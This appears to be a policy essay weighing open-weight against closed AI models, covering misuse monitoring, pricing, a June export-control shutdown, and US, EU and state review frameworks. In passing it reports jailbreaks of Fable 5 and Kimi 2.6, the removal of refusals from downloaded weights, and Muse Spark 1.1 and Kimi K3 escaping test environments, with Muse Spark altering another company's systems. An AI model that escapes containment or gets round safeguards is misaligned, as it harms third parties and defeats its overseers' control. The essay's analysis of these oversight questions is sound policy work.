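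Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that those models had given limited help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on viruses related to smallpox. No filter stopped it, because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The remaining two cases involved toxins, some of which could lead to medicines as well as weapons.

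Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so its report is evidence of worrying research, not of attempts to build a weapon. Outsiders can't check its judgements because it withholds the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic also sells a monitored service, so it has a commercial interest in showing that monitoring works. Still, the details raise the question of what anyone would have noticed if the scientists had used a downloaded model.

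If the model in the chikungunya case had been open-weight, its developer would have had no request to block, no reason to investigate and no accounts to ban. Somebody else might have noticed later, such as the funding body that read the application or a company that screened a DNA order. A firm renting out the machines might have had billing records, but it would not normally read its customers' work. In a similar situation, one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a Chinese researcher building software to plan attacks on air defences used Claude and also ran another model on a private network. Anthropic's report mentions the other model, but that model's developer may never have known about the work.

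The Hugging Face attack also shows how much an investigation can depend on a provider's records. Hugging Face said in its first account that it didn't know whether the intruder had used a closed model or an open-weight one. OpenAI noticed the unusual activity itself and contacted the company. If the intruder had been running a downloaded model, nobody could have alerted Hugging Face this way.

Attackers also use closed services. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Attackers who use Claude despite the monitoring presumably find it more useful or convenient than the models they could download, or don't expect Anthropic to catch them. The first reason will matter less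 as open-weight models improve.

Comparing known cases of misuse between closed and open-weight models is misleading. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total covers violations of every kind, so it is a poor measure of serious harm, but no developer could produce even a rough equivalent for people who run its weights privately. If more cases are known for closed models, the only reason may be that their developers can monitor use.

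Demonstrations by researchers can show that a model's refusals fail, but not how much its answers would help an attacker. CBS News reports, for example, that the security company Mindgard took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for making bombs and the nerve agent sarin.

### Measurements that could settle the question

For cybersecurity, the most useful measurements would compare how quickly attackers and defenders act after a capable model is released for download. Researchers could record when maintainers learn of each flaw, when they publish a patch, when half of the affected machines have installed it, and when someone first exploits the flaw. If installation speeds up more than exploitation after several such releases, that would support the case for open weights, but if more systems are attacked before their owners install the patches, that would support the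 case for a delay.

Closed models are improving at the same time, so a single before-and-after comparison wouldn't be enough. Researchers could look for changes after each release of weights, and compare software maintained by paid staff with software maintained by volunteers. The results would also help developers decide how long a head start to give defenders.

Measuring misuse of open-weight models requires evidence from outside the developer. Police and security firms could record which models they find on seized machines or inside malicious software, and how often they can't identify the model. Without a count of the unidentified cases, a low count of open-weight models could mean either that criminals rarely use them or that investigators rarely identify them.

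In biology, counting attacks would come too late, because the measurement is meant to help prevent them. The best substitute is another laboratory trial, using a current open-weight model with its refusals removed and including trained biologists as well as novices. If about 6.6% of the comparison group finish the tasks, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as that trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

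Researchers would also have to decide what a positive result means for the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found AI made success five times as likely, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but reviewers could use it to connect laboratory success with public risk, and revise it as vaccine production and the screening of DNA orders improve.

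## Whether open release spreads power

Supporters of open release think that preventing a few companies from controlling AI is worth giving attackers some help. Whether they are right depends partly on how much power open release spreads. Power over AI takes at least three forms. Market power is control over prices and the choice of suppliers. Power over use is control over who may run a model and for what. The power to build is the ability to train the next model. A hospital that downloads a model may escape its old supplier's prices and rules but still be unable to train a replacement.

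### What open models have done to prices

Mozilla tracks the price of the cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's closed flagship from 2023. That price fell about 60-fold in the 45 months to September 2026, or roughly threefold a year. In an earlier edition of its analysis, Mozilla gave open models much of the credit, finding that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models cut prices sharply within a few months in 2024 and forced the rest of the market to respond (Business Standard, 2026). Chips and training methods also improved over those years, and closed developers undercut one another, so open models can't explain the whole fall.

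But there is good reason to think they contributed. Once weights are public, any company with suitable machines can sell access to the model, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Customers who objected could look for another host for the same model, whereas a closed developer's customers would have had to change models.

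This check on prices depends on the licence. DeepSeek's permissive terms let anyone host its models, but Meta requires a separate agreement from larger companies that sell access to Muse Spark Open. The threshold is $20 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' income, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. A firm that can serve a model this large to many customers will often earn more than that. Customers can choose among the seven hosting platforms Meta listed on launch day, but Meta has a say in which large companies compete to sell its model.

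Users seem to keep most of the savings. In July Mozilla reported that open models handled roughly a third of real-world AI usage and took 4% of the revenue. If both figures describe the same market, closed models earned about 12 times as much per unit of use, so developers of open models need other sources of money, such as advertising or investors.

### Where the 88% figure comes from

Hrant Kostanyan wrote in the World Economic Forum's September article on open-weight AI that three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' production use of language models through APIs, the paid connections that let a company's software send requests to a model. Kostanyan credits the estimate to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) based it on a November 2025 survey of 495 people who make decisions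 about AI at American companies.

| Provider | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, the company at the top of its table, and discloses this in the report. Kostanyan's employer, Reflection, develops open-weight models and would benefit if readers worried about the dominance of closed ones. The estimate could still be right, but only interested parties support it.

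It is also unclear whether the figure measures spending or usage. Respondents reported how much of their AI work each model did, and Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the size of each business to approximate dollars spent. They call the result "spend" in one sentence and "usage" soon afterwards. If a company does half its work with an open model that costs a tenth as much as its closed one, the open model accounts for 50% of the usage but only 9% of the spending. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines pays no API provider, so the survey may miss some of that use.

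The survey is a year old, predates Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, and covers only the United States. Kostanyan's article mentions the US limit, but the web page's one-line description omits it and says that three providers "control" 88% of enterprise use.

Still, open models' share fell from 19% to 11% in a year, which gives some reason to doubt that large companies will adopt open models just because the models are good. Tully and colleagues attribute part of the fall to Meta, which released no major new Llama model after April 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI lost nearly half its share to Anthropic and Google. Large customers did benefit from competition, but mostly between closed developers.

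A May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla suggests why. Among developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with many using both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. The production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. The developers' most common complaints were the cost of computing and worries about security or compliance. Even when the weights are free, an organization such as a bank still needs staff and tools to run the model reliably.

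Smaller customers behave differently. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google as the company receiving the most text requests on the OpenRouter marketplace. Google had led for 51 weeks, according to Mozilla.

### What downloads can and can't show

The market for open models also has a dominant supplier, Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads, including automated ones, of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about 46% of the total and nearly twice as many as Meta's Llama.

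Hugging Face's download counts are a poor guide to how much people use each model. The site counts every request for a file, including those from automated tests that fetch the same small model again and again. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

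A lead in downloads also gives a developer less power than a lead in subscriptions, because people can switch to another model without the developer's permission. Lambert and Brand describe three periods since late 2023 in which models from Europe, then the United States, then China accounted for more than half of downloads. Two changes of leader in that time is a lot for a market in which one model family has nearly half of all downloads.

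### How long a closed lead lasts

A closed developer can charge extra only for what open models can't yet do, so its market power depends on how quickly they catch up.

| What the comparison covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

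Mozilla made the task-length estimate, and the research group Epoch AI made the others. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability uses an index that combines many benchmarks. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The hacking and furniture results appear in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Using METR's data on how long tasks take a skilled person, Mozilla found that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that pace, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, the best open model does so on tasks of about seven hours.

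Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That extrapolation deserves little trust, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in the spring that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since the previous October. The index that put the lag at about three months in December isn't directly comparable with Mozilla's or Epoch AI's measure.

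The gap matters more for some kinds of work than others. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. But on a test of professional work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of that size means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time, and a law firm might well pay extra for that advantage.

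Open release reduces market power, mainly by limiting what anyone can charge for abilities more than a few months old. Start-ups and independent developers have gained most. Developers of closed models keep their pricing power for the most advanced abilities, and at the end of 2025 they still had most of the business from large American companies.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the American government to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls, the rules that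 govern sending sensitive technology abroad.

The government didn't specify the danger in its letter. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

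Commerce withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day. Anthropic's older models had stayed available throughout, so customers lost only its newest abilities, though they could not have known that the interruption would be so short. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

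If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, a company with a copy on its own machines could have carried on working that evening. Others would have had less protection:

- A customer using the same weights through an American hosting company could have lost access, because the government could have sent the host a similar order.
- Somebody who had not yet downloaded the file might have found that American sites had taken it down.
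- A multinational with a copy might have stopped using it anyway, on its lawyers' advice.

The users safest from a cutoff would have been those who had the weights, had the machines to run them and were outside the reach of American regulators. That protection is much of the appeal of open weights for governments outside the United States. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights end the reliance on a single supplier that lets one government switch off another country's capability overnight. The June order showed that such a cutoff is possible.

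Publishing a model's weights makes a government's power to block it much weaker after release, but doesn't remove that power. The government acted in June because of one narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights altogether, so a government that applied the same standard to open models would want to stop a model this capable before release. If open release became the norm, officials would have more reason to intervene early.

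### What it takes to use Muse Spark Open

A copy of the weights gives its owner control only if the owner can run it. Meta presents Muse Spark Open as a model for the desktop, running on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits each, the model's 816 billion parameters would take up 1,632 gigabytes, more than the 1,024 available. The model has to use about 10 bits or fewer per parameter to fit.

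The model also has to run fast enough. It uses 42 billion parameters to produce each token, which at 8 bits apiece means reading 42 gigabytes from memory. Apple's machines can read 1.2 terabytes a second. If the two computers take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second for a single request. That would be enough for one programmer, but not for a hospital with thousands of staff. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that open-weight models can need a lot of computing power and expertise to run at scale. Most organisations would depend on a hosting company, though they could switch to another.

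People with less hardware can only run weaker models. On the general index that Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best model for a single chip was 23 points below it.

Meta also keeps some legal control over how people use the model. The licence bans use in critical infrastructure, so an electricity company can't legally run the grid with Muse Spark Open, however securely it stores the file. DeepSeek's MIT-style licence doesn't impose such limits.

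The people who gain this control may also use it against others. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that governments and companies have the private records and specialists needed to customise a model for monitoring and classifying people. A welfare agency with its own copy no longer has to follow an AI company's rules, but its claimants have gained nothing and may have lost an outside check. (A closed developer could also be happy to sell to the agency.)

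Open release nevertheless makes the clearest difference to control over how models are used. Organisations that can afford the hardware to run them benefit first, and individuals benefit much less.

### Who can build the next model

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West stated an older objection in the title of their 2024 paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*. Critics who take this view focus on what produced the weights rather than the weights themselves. Two essays made versions of the argument in 2026, one from the left and one from the right.

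Truthout focuses on infrastructure. An organisation that downloads a model may depend less on the model's developer, but it still needs chips, where Nvidia leads, and often cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead. All four companies signed the July open letter. They can earn money from an open model no matter who made it, so open release may take power from model developers and give some of it to their computing suppliers. Nvidia has also become a leading publisher of open models, and Hugging Face (2026) calls it the strongest contributor among the large technology companies.

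"Anyone can download the weights; almost no one can produce them," the engineer Stephen Pimentel writes in an essay published by Blaze Media (2026). He compares open weights to a frozen dinner and a fully open model to a cookbook. The leading open models come from well-funded companies, whereas volunteers wrote much of the free software to which people often compare open weights. DeepSeek reportedly closed a funding round of more than $7 billion, and Moonshot raised about $2 billion.

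Most developers of open-weight models don't publish everything needed to train them, so users rely on developers for a successor. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand measured on OpenRouter. A year later, Meta's share had fallen to zero. Existing copies of Llama still worked, but users wanted better models and got them from other companies instead of building their own.

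A developer can also release some models openly and keep others closed. Alibaba makes the most downloaded family of open models, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Meta also kept Muse Wonder closed.

Some evidence counts against the critics, because training a strong model may take less computing power than the size of these companies suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times as high. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost $8 million, which a rich university or a small country could pay.

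But $8 million would cover only the final training run, not the salaries, data and failed experiments that help explain why Moonshot needed about $2 billion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost certainly cost more than $8 million to train. An outsider without a training recipe could also easily waste the money.

Open weights also give smaller developers a better starting point. They can fine-tune a published model for a new language or trade, and the Muse Spark Open licence also lets them distil smaller models, according to Financial Express. Closed developers often forbid distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms by distilling its models, Hindustan Times notes. An adapted model can be a product with customers even if its maker could never have trained the original.

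A few projects publish more than the finished model. The OLMo programme at Ai2, an American research institute, releases its training data, code and intermediate versions. Pimentel observes that OLMo ranks first on every index of openness and near the bottom on capability. OLMo is probably more useful than Kimi K3 for learning how to train a model, but neither is enough for somebody who wants to compete with OpenAI next year.

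### Whether Chinese models replace one dependence with another

Many users of open weights now rely on Chinese companies for their next model. By February 2026, 70% of the new fine-tuned and adapted versions that Lambert and Brand counted were built on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. In October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without that week's releases of Muse Spark Open and Reflection's first model, Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. The two releases roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

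A directive from China's State Council promotes open-weight releases as a way to win users abroad and reduce dependence on American closed models, according to UC Today, which draws on Mozilla's report. The Chinese government could also discourage releases for strategic reasons. In a July 2026 speech at a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for more open source and warned about AI's advance. The Wire China suggests that Beijing may now need to set limits.

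Even so, this dependence is milder than that of Anthropic's customers in June, when an American order stopped them from using a model they already relied on. If Beijing banned open releases tomorrow, people would keep the Chinese models they had downloaded and lose only future versions. How much this mattered would depend on the alternatives. Users who switched to the best American open model in early December would have lost roughly three months of progress at first, and more if American developers then had less reason to publish.

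Large American companies would be affected least. In the survey by Tully and colleagues, Chinese models accounted for only about 1% of these companies' API use, although start-ups had adopted the models much more widely.

Censorship is harder to escape, because it can be built into the downloaded model. Kostanyan raises this issue in the World Economic Forum article and urges countries to develop their own open-weight models. An owner can retrain a model that avoids certain political subjects, but first has to find the gaps, which takes a lot of testing without the training data. The same is true of an American model with biases its owner doesn't share.

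The critics are mostly right about the power to build models. Open weights have let many more people adapt models, but training a leading one still takes money, chips and knowledge that few organisations have. Those organisations are in more than one country, though, and competition gives each a reason to keep publishing. Public computing and published training recipes would add more new builders than another set of weights would. The open letter asks governments to pay for computing access and datasets, which could help outsiders. Truthout objects that the public would be paying to create markets for technology that private companies control.

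## Who should conduct the review and whether it can bind anyone

A developer can ignore a review that nobody enforces. But whoever can stop a release also helps decide who gets capable AI, and supporters of open release don't want any one company or office to have that power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if a developer can't earn anything from a model until the White House approves it, officials can demand concessions in return. The institute says the early demands might serve the public, but officials could later use the same leverage to restrict speech.

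A review becomes both more useful and more dangerous as it binds more developers. A company's board can block only that company's models, so it has little power over anyone else, but blocking a model achieves little if a rival publishes an equivalent one. A government can bind every developer in its territory.

### Meta's board of directors

In the essay Meta published in August, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how the company deploys superintelligence. Meta is therefore giving its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and the board will review whether each release meets them. He encourages other laboratories to set up something similar and thinks an industry-wide version would help.

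Directors can see confidential test results and act on them before the weights are public, which few outsiders can do. But Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled. He holds most of the shareholders' votes, so he can choose the directors. A director who blocked a release he badly wanted could lose their seat at the next election. Zuckerberg replies that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases. That is a fair answer to his competitors, but it doesn't make Meta's directors more independent.

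The directors also answer to a company that would suffer only a small part of the harm from an epidemic or a wave of break-ins. The essay doesn't explain what happens if a model fails their review, or whether the public would hear about it. The board would be a stronger check if it hired its own testers, published its criteria before testing began and explained its decision afterwards.

On 29 September executives from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump under which each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump,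 Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

Trump announced a federal task force on AI five days later, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's leader, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation. Such a body could enforce its rules if it could fine or expel members. But the largest companies would probably write those rules, and smaller open-weight developers would have to follow them.

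### Outside testers

Outside testers may be less independent than they seem, because the developer usually chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests and on vendors the companies select. A vendor that depends on such contracts has a reason not to upset its customers. The federation proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit testers and arrange their funding, so that they wouldn't lose work for writing a critical report.

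Testers also depend on the developer for access, as METR did in the gpt-oss review. A developer of open-weight models has less excuse for restricting access than a developer of closed ones, because it is about to release the weights to everyone. The main reason to withhold them from a tester is the risk of a leak, and the developer can largely avoid that by having the tester work on its own machines.

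METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines made the final decision on Inkling itself. A tester without a veto can still pressure a developer by publishing its findings, unless its contract lets the developer approve them first. At a minimum, a contract could let the tester announce that it had too little access or time to reach a conclusion.

Testing can cause harm. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives an example in a Tech Policy Press article, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Irregular, an independent testing company, misconfigured a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The model got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it put the model on sale. Anyone who accredits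 testers should therefore check that they can contain a model as well as measure it.

### The American framework

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine advanced models before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or permit requirements, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory scheme without authority from an existing or new statute.

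Officials previewed the framework for AI companies on 4 August. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials want the version closest to launch, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A mixed group of administration officials reviews the model. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

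Open-weight models are exempt from the US tests, according to people familiar with the meeting. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reported their account and called the exemption a setback for Amodei, who wants compulsory tests for open and closed models alike. The next day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had also told the companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

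It is hard to establish whether they have extended it since, because the text is secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models covered by the text among the things the public didn't know. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents, that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The evidence for the exemption therefore comes from August accounts that outsiders can't check against the text.

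Recent pressure in Congress has favored keeping open-weight models available and building more American ones. A November report by House Republicans warned about dependence on Chinese models and recommended that the United States develop its own open-weight ecosystem. In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

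Oddly, the exemption means that a developer faces a government review if it keeps its model behind filters and monitoring, but not if it is about to give up both. Fortune notes that the exemption may also help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. One practical reason for it is that Moonshot is unlikely to send an unreleased model to Washington, but that doesn't apply to Meta or Amazon.

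The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A developer of closed models that considers declining to take part must weigh the fact that in June the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. If the paper is right, officials can stop a release in practice, but no published criteria limit them and a developer has no clear decision to appeal. That is a poor way out of the dilemma, because published criteria and appealable decisions would make the government's power to block releases safer.

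The government's own testing centre is also in a weak position. By May the centre, part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five leading American laboratories had agreed to give it early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But it had no permanent basis in law. Its director, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days in April, following White House concerns about his ties to Anthropic, and his successor resigned within months.

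In November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people think a closer link to the president could bring it more money. That link would also make it easier for a president to suppress an unwelcome result.

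Congress could reduce the danger by separating testing from the power to block a release. One agency, whose director the president can't easily dismiss, would run the tests and publish the results. A different body would decide whether to block the release, using criteria written in advance, and the developer could appeal to a court. Officials could still abuse this system, but they would have to do it in public. An appeal would take time, but a wrongly delayed model could still be released later.

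### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act also has an exemption for open-source models, but it does not cover the models that pose the greatest risks. Constantin explains that genuinely open-source models are exempt from the part of Article 53 that requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Their developers must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

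The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them, including adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download the weights. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below the compute threshold. A strong open-weight model could therefore escape the stricter duties unless the Commission designated it.

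Even for a model above the threshold, the developer does the testing and needs no approval before release. The Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, that demand would have to come before publication to be effective.

Three American states have passed laws on the largest developers. [The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.]

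| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, and from 2028 undergo an independent audit every year |

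These three laws require developers to disclose information, but they don't require permission to publish a model's weights. Meta can release weights under all three if it follows its own framework and makes the required reports. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company of Meta's size.

The size thresholds leave gaps. New York's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they can miss a company that gives its models away. Anthropic's proposed framework could miss such a company too. California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kimi K2.5 would fall far below that threshold, and GPT-5 would also fall below it if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations is right.

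Incident reports will also reveal less about open-weight models, because their developers can't see how people use them. The deadline of 72 hours or 15 days doesn't help if the developer never learns that its model was involved. Illinois's audits may be more useful, though an annual audit would often come too late to affect a release. Meta, for example, released seven models or versions between April and October 2026.

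Congress could override some of this. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress and six more governorships. Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Whether open models should face the same review

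MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models, but he thinks they should face the same government review as closed ones. He argues that a developer has to reduce the risks of ordinary use whether or not it publishes the weights. He points to Meta, which was planning to publish Muse Spark 1.2 soon after version 1.1 had broken into another company's systems. That plan gave Meta no reason to test version 1.2 less thoroughly. He adds that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped from its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

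Critics of this idea say that testing safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. That understates the difference between open and closed models, since the provider of a closed model can watch customers fine-tune it and cut them off. A better answer is that a reviewer can remove the refusals before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the objection applies only to reviews that measure whether the model refuses.

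MacCarthy accepts that a review can't bind anyone unless the government can ban a model that fails. He thinks a ban is partly enforceable, because people need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and all of these are subject to American law. The reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

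The largest models can be downloaded in minutes only over fast connections. A data centre with a 10-gigabit connection could download Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about 21 minutes, but a home with a 100-megabit connection would need about 35 hours. Slow downloads don't make the ban effective, because a single copy beyond the reach of American law is enough to supply everyone else.

A ban would do more to stop people from running the largest models than smaller ones. A cloud company can easily stop offering a banned model, but it can't easily stop a customer from renting bare machines and loading the file privately unless it inspects what its customers do. Someone with the right hardware doesn't need a cloud company. Meta, for example, ran Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers. The ban would therefore become less effective as models became easier to run.

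MacCarthy draws comparisons with gun bans and copyright enforcement. Gun bans have worked in many countries, although criminals break them. Copyright is the closer comparison, because copying a file costs almost nothing, while a gun costs money to make and is hard to hide at a border. Copyright enforcement makes illegal copies less convenient and keeps most businesses away from them, but it has never got rid of them.

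That would still help against common crimes such as fraud, where the harm depends on how many people take part. It would help less against a well-organised group planning a single disastrous attack. An unskilled person working alone falls somewhere in between, since the people who most need a model's help are often the least able to find a hidden copy and run it.

A ban would mostly burden lawful users. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, according to the November report by House Republicans, summarised in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The figure may understate their use, because it excludes companies running private copies. Anysphere, for example, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. However, MacCarthy would ban only models that had failed an assessment, so businesses could keep using the rest.

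The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* raises the problem of jurisdiction, since foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States does to its own developers. This is a strong argument against restricting American models that are no more dangerous than Chinese ones. It is weaker when an American model is the first to have a dangerous ability, because withholding that model would delay the ability's spread.

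MacCarthy has the better of the argument about testing, and the critics have the better of the argument about bans on foreign models.

### What China's participation would change

No international body can stop a developer from publishing weights. International efforts mostly offer shared advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the evidence, and the Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities.

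MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could agree on narrow technical matters such as biological attacks and loss of control, even while disagreeing over chips. The two countries already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks. He would also make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed. In his view, exempting open-weight models gives up American bargaining power. That power may be modest, since Chinese developers can reach many users elsewhere and the Chinese government promotes open releases partly for political influence.

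An agreement between the two governments would still cover most of the leading open-weight developers. It would also weaken the complaint that testing merely lets China take the lead, because developers in both countries would face the same delay.

The United States and China could check each other's open-weight models more easily than their closed ones. If China approved a model that should have failed review, American testers could find out by downloading it the next day and removing its refusals. They couldn't undo the release, but they could expose the breach, and the fear of exposure might discourage dishonest reviews later. Outside testers couldn't run this check on a closed model that a government used in secret.

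The same agreement would worry people who fear concentrated power, because the US and Chinese governments would decide which models the rest of the world could download. Some countries rely on open weights to avoid depending on either of them. Giving other countries seats on the reviewing body and the right to see its evidence would make the review fairer but slower, and the two governments might refuse to share test results that showed how to build a weapon.

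### Unfinished models for the government

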